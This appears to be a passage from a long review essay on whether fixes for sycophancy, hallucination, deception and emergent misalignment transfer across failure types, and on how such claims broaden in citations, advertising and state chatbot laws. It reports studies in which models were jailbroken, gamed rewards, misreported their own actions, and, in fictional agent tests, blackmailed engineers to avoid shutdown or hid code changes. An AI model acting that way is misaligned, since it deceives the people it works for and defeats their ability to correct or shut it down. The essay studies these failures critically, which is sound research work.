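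In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison, between a model and retrained copies of it. They began with a version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, that they had trained only to be helpful. More than 90% of its responses to harmful requests were unsafe. They trained each copy on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safe answers to one kind of harmful request, either harassment or illegal acts. They removed harassment examples that involved weapons and illegal-acts examples that involved misinformation so they could test those categories separately. Even the least successful copy gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original.

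They call this effect emergent alignment. It is large, but every test item required the same behaviour, not helping with something harmful. A model that refused every request would also get a perfect score, although the helpful examples make blanket refusal less likely.

Another of their results bears more directly on a common cause. The safe answers followed one of four ethical outlooks. Copies of the model trained only on a narrow set of consequentialist answers also agreed more with general consequentialist statements than with statements about duty. A shared "character" behind the model's answers would explain this, but the copies might only have learned some consequentialist vocabulary.

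A fix can transfer only slightly to new situations even when the behaviour stays the same. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes AI agents that have an incentive to mislead customers. Honesty training lowered their deception rate in new situations from 21% to 17–18%. The experiments used fairly little training data, so honesty training may be able to lower the rate further.

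### One recipe for two failures

Some fixes work on failures that few people would put under one label. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, treat both failures in the title as sensitivity to text that should make no difference. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to fulfil a request it would normally refuse, for instance by asking it to play a character who never says no. Consistency training has three steps:

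1. Ask the model a plain question and record its answer.
2. Add the irrelevant text, such as "I like answer A".
3. Train the model to give the recorded answer to the altered prompt.

A variant matches the model's activations on the two prompts instead of its answers.

To reduce sycophancy, Irpan and colleagues trained models on three sets of questions and tested them on new questions from MMLU. In both training and testing, the user suggested a wrong answer. After training to match activations, Gemma 2 2B resisted the suggestion on 64% of the test questions, up from 49%.

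The jailbreak test was harder because it included unfamiliar jailbreaks as well as familiar ones. On one collection of harmful requests, matching answers cut the success rate of jailbreaks against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. The model also refused more harmless requests that looked harmful.

However, Irpan and colleagues trained for the two failures separately. They showed that the same method works on both, but they did not show that a model trained against sycophancy also resists jailbreaks. Their comparison of two variants of the method suggests that the failures have different causes. Matching activations reduced sycophancy about as well as matching answers did, but it left Gemini with an average jailbreak success rate of 38.1%, compared with 5.7% for matching answers.

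The same recipe can also make a failure worse. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied the recipe to open models that they had trained to misbehave. The table shows the average change in each failure, in percentage points.

| Failure | Matching answers | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | −48.5 | −55.2 |
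| Emergent misalignment (misbehaving on many topics after training on one) | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The increase of 10.0 points could be chance, since sycophancy fell in 35% of those runs. With matched activations, it fell in only 10%.

Africa and Mani explain why their sycophancy results differ from those of Irpan and colleagues. Consistency training copies whatever the model does on the plain prompt. An ordinary model usually answers a plain question without sycophancy, but Africa and Mani's models were often sycophantic even on plain questions, so the training reinforced the failure. A developer who reports that consistency training "reduces sycophancy" therefore also needs to describe how the model behaved before training.

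### A common cause that survives the fix

Gupta, Zhang and Jin have both looked for a common cause of one group of failures and measured how well fixes transfer. Their 2026 paper, *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied four kinds of misleading hints in multiple-choice questions: a user's suggested answer, a wrong answer that the prompt attributes to the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and a worked example with a wrong label. Only the first is sycophancy in the usual sense.

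They looked for the attention heads involved in the errors that hints cause. Attention heads are parts of the model that move information from one token to another. To test a head, they replaced its output with what it produces when the prompt contains no hint. In three models, doing this to eight heads reversed 69% to 92% of the errors, while doing it to eight random heads reversed at most 8%. When they left one kind of hint out of the search, replacing the outputs of the heads they found still reversed 60% to 98% of the errors from that kind of hint in the two models they checked.

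Several failures went away when Gupta and colleagues changed the suspected cause, which is strong evidence that those failures share it. But the heads play only a modest role in sycophancy in free-form answers. In a larger model, Qwen 2.5 14B, the effect involved more heads.

These failures should be the most likely to respond to the same fix. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) used four consistency methods to train two small models on one type of hint, a suggested answer, then tested them on that hint and five others. All four methods made the models follow suggested answers less often. In Gemma 2 2B, two methods removed about half of the suggested answers' effect, and the other two removed at least three quarters.

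Transfer to the other hints was weaker. In Llama 3.1 8B, matching answers lowered the average rate for those hints by only 0.05 percentage points. A reinforcement learning method transferred best, but in Gemma much of its advantage came from a new preference for option D, which the model chose on 54% of questions without a hint. A model that tends to answer D will follow fewer hints towards A, B and C even if it has learned nothing about hints.

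Even the hint used in training, which always came at the start of the prompt, could work again if it was moved. When Gupta and colleagues compared hints that had originally been about equally effective, matching activations in Llama removed 82% of the effect of hints placed before the answer options, but only 17% for those placed after. Correct hints also lost about as much influence as wrong ones. A developer who tested only wrong hints in the usual place would have missed both problems.

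The shared heads still contributed to errors after training. Resetting them corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, compared with at most 12% for random heads. The two methods that act on the model's internal processing mainly changed earlier layers. The training may have reduced how much of the familiar hint reaches the shared heads, which would help explain why other hints still reach them.

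### Emergent misalignment and persona vectors

Training on one subject can spread a failure to many others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports the rate of such answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. The models had apparently learned something about the kind of person who would write such code for an unsuspecting user.

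One explanation is that models learn to imitate many characters during pretraining, and narrow training then selects one of them. Persona vectors are directions in a model's activations that represent character traits. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes how researchers used contrasting prompts to extract these vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, then used them to predict and control the changes that narrow training causes. If one direction affects a wide range of behaviour, a fix that acts on it could have an equally wide effect.

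But a vector called "sycophancy" does not necessarily represent every subtype. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) breaks down by type the responses used to derive one such vector, and they rarely contained emotional validation. Removing that vector might do little to reduce emotional validation, whatever its effect on other subtypes.

Nadaf tested for a common cause in Qwen2.5 14B by intervening on it. Before any harmful training, Nadaf ran the model on identical responses twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations pointed in similar directions in four unrelated domains. Nadaf then removed the shared directions from the model's activations throughout harmful training. This cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions changed nothing.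 Adding the shared directions to the original model, without any harmful training, made up to 45.4% of answers misaligned.

These results are strong evidence that, in this model, one internal structure can produce misalignment across many subjects. The prevention result is harder to interpret. Blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may not have learned the harmful lesson at all. Nadaf's own training runs on code did not reproduce Betley and colleagues' contrast. In those runs, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

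Other experiments also suggest that emergent misalignment is less uniform than it would be if a single switch controlled it. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It emerged late in training, after the models had nearly mastered the narrow task, so stopping earlier could often prevent it.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, using 8 models and 13 sets of training data. Models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour could have very different mixes of the eight kinds. If a single tendency raised all eight in fixed proportions, models with similar overall rates should have similar mixes. So either several causes are involved, or one cause affects different models in different ways.

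### Why a failure can spread further than its fix

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024) was an early sign that a failure may spread to new subtypes that its fix does not reliably cover. As Ye and colleagues summarise it, models that learned to seek approval in simple interactions could go on to seek reward in more strategic ways. Standard harmlessness training did not reliably prevent this.

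Anthropic encountered a similar gap with its Claude 4 models. In fictional test scenarios, the models worked as agents, using tools and acting without step-by-step instructions from a user, and sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) largely attributes this to missing safety training, since nearly all of the existing harmlessness training consisted of chats without tools. That training had been enough for models that people mostly used for chat, but it did not prevent blackmail by agents.

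They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 further in different ways and tested it on blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The table shows the average rate of misaligned behaviour.

| Extra training | Amount of text, in tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Agents that resist temptations similar to those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | About 29 million | About 3% |
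| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data are the best example here of a fix that works far from its training data. In those chats, Claude only discusses a difficult choice that the user has to make, while in the tests Claude has to choose and can act. Both involve someone who could reach a goal by breaking norms or evading oversight.

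Most of the improvement came from the quality of the answers rather than the theme of the dilemmas. When Kutasov and colleagues used the same kind of dilemmas but skipped the last step in preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution better, the misalignment rate was 19%. They think the model learned ethical reasoning that it could apply elsewhere, although they do not fully understand why the method works.

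The models in the last two rows of the table did about equally well there but behaved differently elsewhere. The model trained on advice did best on a broader automated assessment, while training on scenarios like the tests had not reduced misalignment on that assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had received the test-like training, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. A developer who looked only at the blackmail rate would have badly overestimated how well that fix worked.

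The 1% figure for the advice method may be somewhat optimistic, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their data against the same three tests. They also do not expect the method to stop a model from learning to reward hack when its training environment encourages it. A later post on Anthropic's alignment blog describes simulated agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript, despite the company's progress on the original blackmail tests.

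Part of the asymmetry between failures and fixes comes from how people judge them. Misaligned answers to 6% of unrelated questions are enough to show that a failure has spread, but a fix that prevented only 6% of failures would be considered weak. Kutasov and colleagues also suggest that where safety training leaves a gap, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction in which AI systems behave badly.

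In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), differences in the length of the training responses explained most of why a few good examples seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost immediately. After the researchers corrected for length, further training could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. Nadaf found that three ways of editing a model's weights after harmful training failed to remove the misalignment. A fix that prevents a failure during training may therefore not remove it afterwards.

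### Common causes and similar tests

The table sorts the main results by how the test differed from the training and what best explains the outcome.

| Fix | What the test changed | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Training on relationship advice | The subject of the advice | Topic transfer, if the new data caused the improvement |
| Safe answers to one kind of harmful request | The kind of harm | Topic transfer, possibly helped by a shared character |
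| Consistency training against sycophancy or jailbreaks | The questions and some of the jailbreaks | One recipe that works on two failures |
| Consistency training on suggested answers | The kind of hint | A common cause that the fix leaves mostly intact |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | Who must choose, and whether they can act | A broad effect, perhaps from shared ethical reasoning |
| Blocking persona directions during harmful training | The subject of the conversation | A common cause, in one model |

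The shared attention heads and Nadaf's persona directions provide the most direct evidence that different failures share a cause, because the researchers intervened on the suspected causes. But neither cause matches any of the three umbrella labels. The heads contribute to one form of sycophancy and to several errors unrelated to pleasing a user, but they play only a small part in sycophancy in ordinary conversation. The persona directions affect an even wider range of bad behaviour. A developer who fixed either cause could reasonably expect a broad benefit, but it would be inaccurate to call the result a fix for "sycophancy" or "deception".

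## How a narrow result becomes a broad public claim

Most people who hear about a fix for hallucination or sycophancy never read the experiment. They learn of it from a title, a citation, a release note, an advertisement or a law, and someone shortens the description at each step. The shorter versions usually omit the details that limit the result: which model the researchers tested, on which questions, for which subtype of failure, and how large the effect was.

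### From experiment to citation

A title can omit most of these details and still be true. Irpan and colleagues' title, *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, includes no model, dataset, subtype or effect size. "Helps" is a fair hedge, but readers can't tell from the title that the sycophancy tests involved only wrong suggestions in multiple-choice questions.

Someone who cites a paper can restore a detail that broader descriptions leave out. Ye and colleagues cite this paper as a promising approach to only one cell of their taxonomy, open agreement with checkable false claims. Their citation specifies the subtype of failure, but not the model tested or the size of the effect.

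They are less careful with Anthropic's work on personal advice, which they summarize as showing that synthetic training data cut sycophancy in relationship conversations by roughly half. Anthropic reported that drop as a comparison between two generations of Claude, and wrote that it could not tell how much the new data had contributed.

Claims that failures are separate can become too broad in the same way. Vennemeyer and colleagues steered sycophantic agreement and praise independently in three models. Ye and colleagues cite this as evidence that the cells of their taxonomy "reflect separable internal processes", but the experiment covered only two of the eight cells. Baez and colleagues tested another pair, giving in on facts and giving in on opinions, and found little separation under steering in one of their two models.

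### Why "X reduces hallucination" sounds so broad

"X reduces hallucination" resembles what linguists call a generic sentence, which makes a general statement about a kind of thing without specifying how many cases it covers. The standard example is "Birds fly", which is true even though penguins don't fly. *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* notes that one boy who has no interest in trucks disproves "All boys play with trucks" but not "Boys play with trucks".

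The share of exceptions people tolerate in a generalization varies widely. *Generalizing About Striking Properties* points out that about half of ducks are exceptions to "Ducks lay eggs", and perhaps 99% of sharks are exceptions to "Sharks attack people". In an earlier experiment it describes, adults still accepted sentences like the duck one 85% of the time and sentences like the shark one 77% of the time.

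Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010), in *Generic Statements Require Little Evidence for Acceptance but Have Powerful Implications*, compared how much evidence people need to accept a generic statement with what they conclude from it. They used invented animals so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. In one task, participants learned what percentage of "lorches" had purple feathers and judged whether "Lorches have purple feathers" was true. In the other, they read the sentence and estimated the percentage. People accepted the sentence at a wide range of percentages, including 10% and 30%, but those who were given the sentence estimated that nearly all lorches had purple feathers.

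If the same holds for sentences about AI, a claim can grow even when everyone is sincere. For example, a fix might remove most of a model's invented birthdays, which make up 20% of its false answers. A developer who knows these figures may consider "it reduces hallucination" true. A customer who has only the sentence may think the fix removes nearly all false answers, and repeat it in that sense. If someone then finds a type of false answer that the fix doesn't affect, the developer can treat it as an exception, as the penguin is to "birds fly". But the experiments concerned the features of animals, so applying them to claims about the effects of AI methods is an extrapolation.

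People may also generalise more readily about dangerous things. *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* sets out this idea, known as the striking property hypothesis: overlooking a harmful animal is worse than avoiding a harmless one, so people accept "sharks bite swimmers" on the basis of few cases. Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024), in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, found such an effect in three preregistered experiments, but they think earlier work may have overestimated it. The effect would apply to alarming claims at least as much as to reassuring ones. A few vivid cases are enough to make "AI models deceive their users" sound true, and that claim covers as many different failures as "our method reduces deception".

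*Generic Language in Scientific Communication* (DeJesus et al., 2019) examined 1,149 psychology articles and found that 89% used generic sentences to describe their results. In the paper's experiments, online workers and students judged findings stated generically to be more important than similar findings stated more narrowly.

*Generics in science communication* compared generic conclusions with conclusions that used the past tense or a hedge such as "might". The participants, who included scientists and laypeople, took the generic versions to apply more widely. Earlier work with laypeople had found no such difference between generics and the past tense. The participants also rated past-tense conclusions as more credible than generic ones, so a researcher who fears that "reduced errors in the two models we tested" will sound weak may be mistaken.

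Researchers in explainable AI, which tries to make a system's decisions understandable to people, generalise beyond their samples too. Peters and Carman (2023) reviewed 220 user studies in the field. Most drew conclusions about people beyond the population studied, and the quantitative studies with broader conclusions did not tend to have larger samples. The review concerned generalisation across people, not across types of failure, so it supports the point only by analogy.

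Many readers now ask a chatbot to summarise research, and the summary can also broaden a claim that the abstract stated carefully. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. The models often turned a limited finding into a general one, and their summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain broad generalisations.

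### "Hallucination-free" legal research

Lawyers had embarrassed themselves in court by filing briefs that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The legal research companies LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters had good reason to think they had solved this well-known problem. They own large databases of real cases, and they built tools that retrieve documents from these databases and have a language model write an answer based on them. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

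In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested the claim by putting about 200 legal questions to three such tools and to GPT-4 without retrieval. They counted a response as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%, and GPT-4 on 43%.

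The hallucination rate was about 60% lower for Lexis+ AI than for GPT-4, and 23% lower for Westlaw, so retrieval appears to have helped a good deal. "Fewer hallucinations than GPT-4 on our questions" would have been a defensible claim for all three tools.

Three of the errors illustrate what a link to a real document can and cannot prevent:

- Westlaw's tool invented a statement in the federal bankruptcy rules.
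- Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.
- Ask Practical Law AI accepted a user's false premise that Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the decision that legalised same-sex marriage, and added further false details.

A program that compared the answer with the text of the rules could have caught the bankruptcy error. It would have missed the error involving *Casey*, a real case that the tool could link to correctly. The Ginsburg answer would count as sycophancy under the taxonomy by Ye and colleagues, because the tool answered without correcting the user. The one advertised word therefore covered a fabrication, an outdated source and a failure to correct the user.

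LexisNexis could reply that it promised hallucination-free *citations*, not hallucination-free answers. That claim may have been close to the truth, and the 17% figure does not refute it, because Stanford's definition of hallucination also includes false statements attached to real cases. But lawyers who buy a research tool want to know whether the cases support their argument, so a promise that the cases exist is much less useful to them, and the advertisement did not make the difference clear.

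The hallucination rates also need to be read alongside the rates of incomplete answers. Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI, but more than 60% of its responses were incomplete, including refusals to answer. Excluding those, at least two-fifths of its responses were hallucinations, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI, which answered 65% of the questions accurately. Both companies have changed their products since 2024, so these figures apply only to the versions tested.

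### What OpenAI measured for GPT-5

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5 in August 2025 was more precise than the legal advertisements because it specified the test condition, the kind of prompt, the comparison and the size of the improvement. It stated that, with web search enabled and on prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic, the reasoning version's responses were about 80% less likely to contain a factual error than those of its predecessor, o3. The system card also reports tests without web access, and those results differ considerably.

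| Test | Comparison | Earlier model | GPT-5 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-style prompts with web search: responses with a major factual error | Reasoning version against o3 | 22.0% | 4.8% | 78% |
| | Standard version against GPT-4o | 20.6% | 11.6% | 44% |
| SimpleQA without web search: wrong answers | Reasoning version against o3 | 46% | 40% | 13% |
| | Standard version against GPT-4o | 52% | 47% | 10% |

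SimpleQA consists of short factual questions chosen because models found them hard, so a rate of 40% does not describe ordinary use. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of web search, because the questions differed between the two conditions. On three tests of longer factual answers, OpenAI reports that the reasoning version made over five times fewer errors than o3, both with and without browsing. The improvement seems to have been large for long answers and small for obscure facts recalled from memory. The summary "GPT-5 hallucinates 80% less" would therefore mislead a company that plans to use the model without browsing to answer questions about rare facts.

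The sycophancy claim rested on a narrower set of measurements. OpenAI scored responses to conversations that resembled real traffic and could elicit sycophancy. The standard version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, 64% lower than GPT-4o's 0.145. In early measurements on live traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. These improvements are substantial, and the live results make it less likely that the model had merely adapted to a fixed test.

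OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward during training. If the grader in training and the graders in these tests used the same definition of sycophancy, both would have missed any behaviour it left out, and testing on new conversations from live traffic would not have revealed it. This is the coaching problem that Cronbach and Meehl described.

*ELEPHANT*, an outside study of social sycophancy, found that GPT-5 remained substantially sycophantic in conversations about advice and personal conflicts, where it was especially prone to accept users' assumptions. Ye and colleagues contrast this finding with OpenAI's claim.

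The two results are compatible. OpenAI measured a change from an earlier model, while *ELEPHANT* mainly measures how much a model's behaviour differs from people's, and a rate can fall by two-thirds and remain high. The tests also cover different subtypes of sycophancy. A version of GPT-5 that had stopped calling mediocre ideas brilliant would do better on a test of flattery even if it still accepted a user's one-sided account of a quarrel. The system card's phrase "minimizing sycophancy" fits what OpenAI tested better than it fits everything the word covers.

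The card deserves some credit for reporting separate deception tests. It counts a reply as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, such as by claiming that the model completed a task when it had not. On real traffic, the rate of deceptive responses fell from 4.8% for o3 to 2.1% for GPT-5's reasoning version, a reduction of 56%. When OpenAI removed the images that test questions referred to, o3 confidently described the missing images 86.7% of the time and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time, a reduction of about 90%. Reporting both figures lets readers see that the improvement depends on the situation. Neither figure covers cases where a model misleads someone by leaving out a fact about the world.

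### What companies tell their models to avoid

Before a company can measure sycophancy, it has to decide what to discourage. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and Ye and colleagues traced how successive versions of those documents treat sycophancy.

OpenAI's May 2024 specification mentioned sycophancy only in passing, in an instruction that an assistant should not just say yes to everything. By February 2025, the specification had a section on sycophancy, with instructions not to flatter users or change stance solely to agree with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that it called "overly flattering or agreeable". In October 2025, it added a passage on mental health to the specification, with instructions to affirm a user's emotional experience without affirming ungrounded beliefs.

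In the passage of its 2023 constitution that Ye and colleagues cite, Anthropic asked the model to prefer the response least intended to build a relationship with the user, but did not use the word "sycophancy". In the January 2026 version, Anthropic tells Claude to avoid being sycophantic or trying to foster excessive engagement, and groups flattery with manipulation and isolation as corrosive.

Ye and colleagues conclude that OpenAI treats sycophancy mainly as a failure to provide accurate information, and Anthropic mainly as a flaw in how a trusted companion treats a person. The contrast is somewhat too neat, since OpenAI's February 2025 section also warns against handing out praise. Ye and colleagues also criticise both companies for not clearly addressing selective framing, hedging or the omission of other points of view. If both companies announce that they have reduced sycophancy, they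 may mean different behaviours, and a behaviour that neither addresses can remain as common as before.

A person in distress may need to hear that their feelings make sense, and a model that never validated anyone would be cold without being more honest. In its passage on mental health, OpenAI tries to separate validating a person's feelings from endorsing their beliefs. A benchmark that counts every validating sentence cannot make that distinction, so a model could follow its company's specification well and still score poorly.

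### From research to legislation

Legislators now use the same vocabulary. In July 2026, California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered a bill to protect children who use companion chatbots, which can sustain something like a relationship with a user. The committee's staff analysis, *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), distinguishes hallucinations, in which a model introduces falsehoods, from sycophancy, in which it reinforces what the user already believes. It then quotes a letter in which 42 state attorneys general group the two together: "Sycophantic and delusional outputs are dark patterns". A dark pattern is a design that undermines people's ability to choose for themselves.

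The analysis also shows how figures can lose context before they reach a legislature. It reports a Stanford finding that AI answers validated deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people's answers did, but it does not name the models or give the rate for people. If people validated such behaviour 10% of the time, the AI rate would be about 15%; if people did so 40% of the time, it would be about 60%. Either rate would justify concern, but a chatbot at the higher rate would validate such behaviour about four times as often as one at the lower rate.

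According to the committee's analysis, the bill at that stage defined "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences or desires with the primary purpose or effect of optimising engagement. It defined "excessively sycophantic" as doing so to an extent likely to subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision-making or choice.

Such a definition has the advantage of targeting the harm itself, and a developer could not escape it by replacing open praise with something subtler. But nobody can tell from a transcript alone whether a response impaired someone's autonomy. An evaluator would have to study users, and Ye and colleagues object that the definition leaves unclear which chatbot behaviours to study. They cite an experiment by Rathje and co-authors (2025) that separated two of them. Validating language mainly made people enjoy the conversation and think well of the chatbot, while one-sided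 facts mainly made their attitudes more extreme. Under an effects-based definition, a chatbot that gave one-sided facts and never complimented the user could therefore count as more sycophantic than one that used validating language.

Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. The enacted text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), no longer contains the word "sycophantic". Instead, it requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from "using excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" with a child. The wording about impaired autonomy remains only in the definition of a dark pattern, and the ban on dark patterns applies to the design of features such as parental controls, not to what the chatbot writes.

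This clause is much easier to test and comes close to the measure of excess praise that Vennemeyer and colleagues built, but it is also much narrower. A chatbot does not violate it by abandoning a correct answer when a child objects, or by supplying only the facts that suit the child's view. Other clauses cover some related behaviour, such as encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support or claiming a special understanding of the child. The list does not include the use of one-sided facts, which shifted people's attitudes in Rathje's experiment.

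Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 but that most of the new duties begin on 1 July. They expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions. Operators must either determine users' ages or apply the protections to everybody, so the clause on flattery could also change how a chatbot treats adults. Operators face penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

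Unusually, the act requires an operator to support its safety assessment with evidence. Before releasing a new chatbot to children, the operator must assess the risk of serious harm, cite the public benchmarks it consulted, and describe any other evaluations. If it relied on public benchmarks alone, it must justify that choice. In the text on GovBuddy, however, the assessment concerns broad harms, such as severe psychological harm, and the act does not require a matching benchmark for each behaviour it lists. An operator could cite a test of whether the model gives in to users on factual questions and have no evidence about praise. Independent audits must document how the operator tested its protective measures, so they may expose such gaps, but the first are not due until 2029 and smaller companies are exempt until 2032.

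California kept the word "sycophancy" in a law about universities, AB 2392, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. The law sets up a working group to write standards for buying AI systems. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 2392* (2026) defines sycophancy as a tendency to "overly agree with, validate, or flatter" a user, even one who is communicating inaccurate or illegal ideas, for the primary purpose of optimising engagement. Naming three behaviours is helpful, but the definition also requires a purpose. A model may flatter students because human raters rewarded agreement during training, without anyone intending to increase engagement. Read literally, the definition would exclude that model. The earlier version of SB 1119 avoided this problem by including effects as well as purposes.

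The group's standards must ensure that a system does not put engagement above factual accuracy "by using excessive sycophancy". The definition of sycophancy already refers to agreeing "overly", so it is unclear what would make sycophancy excessive. The group has until 1 January 2028 to present its recommendations, so it could still specify separate tests for agreement, validation and flattery.

Unlike SB 1119, which became narrower, New York's bill became broader. In the version the New York State Senate first considered, the relevant clause covered only outputs that "prioritize flattery or sycophancy with the user over the user's safety". The later text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers any outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user" and defines neither "flattery" nor "sycophancy". Governor Hochul signed the legislation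 on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Text | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1119, June 2026 version | Validation that promotes engagement and is likely to impair autonomy | Replaced before passage |
| SB 1119, final version | Excessive praise or flattery, out of proportion to the context | Signed; duty begins 1 July 2027 |
| AB 2392 | Excessive agreement, validation or flattery, mainly to optimise engagement | Signed; recommended standards due by 1 January 2028 |
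| New York, first version | Flattery or sycophancy that takes priority over safety | Replaced before passage |
| New York, final version | Any flattery or sycophancy, undefined | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |

AB 2023, a parallel California bill on chatbots and children, stalled on 30 August when the Senate moved it to the inactive file (LegiScan, *CA AB2023*, 2026). In May 2026, Ye and colleagues described the California and New York proposals and wrote that legislators were defining sycophancy by its consequences. Anyone who cites their description as current law would be wrong about SB 1119 and New York, and only partly right about AB 2392.

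The missing definition in New York matters because the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, and the clause applies at any point in a conversation. A company can reasonably guess that the clause covers telling a child every drawing is a masterpiece. It is harder to tell whether it covers a gentle reply to a bad essay, since the experts Ye and colleagues surveyed disagreed about such behaviour. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection and AI governance nonprofit, also asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" in Levy (2026), *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. The law allows the attorney general to issue regulations, which could settle the question by listing the prohibited behaviours. Without them, a company that reports less sycophancy on its own test will not know whether the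 test covers what the state prohibits.

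## Testing and wording a fix so that the claim fits the evidence

A company can test a fix on several subtypes of sycophancy and claim only what the results support, even though it can't settle what a legislature meant by the word.

### Designing the test

A test that could support a claim about a whole label has four steps:

1. List the subtypes before building the fix, and write down how to tell them apart.
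2. Build the fix using examples of only one subtype.
3. Test it on every subtype, and on a control behaviour that should stay the same.
4. Repeat with a fix built on each of the other subtypes.

The results fill a transfer matrix, with a row for each fix and a column for each failure.

Listing the subtypes before testing a fix stops a developer from redrawing the categories after seeing the results, for example by deciding that the failures the fix missed were never really sycophancy. The developer can separate subtypes by suspected cause or by how they respond to some change. For example, Kim and colleagues sorted wrong answers by whether rephrasing the question could produce the right one. They describe their labels as diagnostics that depend on the test conditions, not as fixed properties of a model. The change that defines the subtypes should differ from the fix. If "semantic illusion"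 means an error that rephrasing can correct, a fix that rephrases questions will do well on semantic illusions almost by definition.

Building a fix on one subtype is hard because its examples may differ from those of other subtypes in more ways than the one being studied. When Baez and colleagues compared giving in on facts with giving in on opinions, they controlled for topic, the wording of the user's objection, number of turns and conversation length, but they still expect that subtle differences remained.

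Testing the control behaviour shows whether a fix works by making a model worse at something else. A model that disagreed with everyone would never be sycophantic, so a sycophancy test should include users who are right. If a fix teaches a model to stand by its answers, the test should also check that the model reconsiders an answer when the user gives good evidence against it. Baez and colleagues' main experiments used only false claims and contested opinions, so they could not measure whether steering also made the models reject true statements.

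### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Before any fix, a model shows each of three failures in 40% of test conversations: abandoning a correct answer under pressure, overpraising weak work, and accepting a user's false assumption. As a control, the test also measures how often the model agrees with users when they are right, which is 95% of the time. Each row describes a copy of the model with one fix, and each cell shows how far the rate fell, in percentage points. A fall is good in the three failure columns and bad in the control column.

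| Fix built on | Abandoned answers | Overpraise | False assumptions | Control: agreement with users who are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned answers | **24** | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Overpraise | 3 | **20** | −8 | 0 |
| False assumptions | 12 | 11 | **18** | 15 |

The bold diagonal shows whether each fix reduces the failure it targets. If a diagonal cell were close to zero, we could learn little about transfer from the rest of its row, because there would be no effect to carry over.

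The other failure cells show transfer, which can differ by direction. The fix for false assumptions reduces overpraise by 11 points, but the fix for overpraise makes the model accept false assumptions 48% of the time, up from 40% (shown as −8). Perhaps the model learned to replace compliments with other ways of pleasing the user.

The fix for abandoned answers barely affects overpraise, and vice versa. Cognitive scientists call this pattern a double dissociation, and Baez and colleagues describe it as the gold-standard evidence that two processes are distinct. But the fix for false assumptions reduces both failures, so two failures that can be changed separately can still share a fix.

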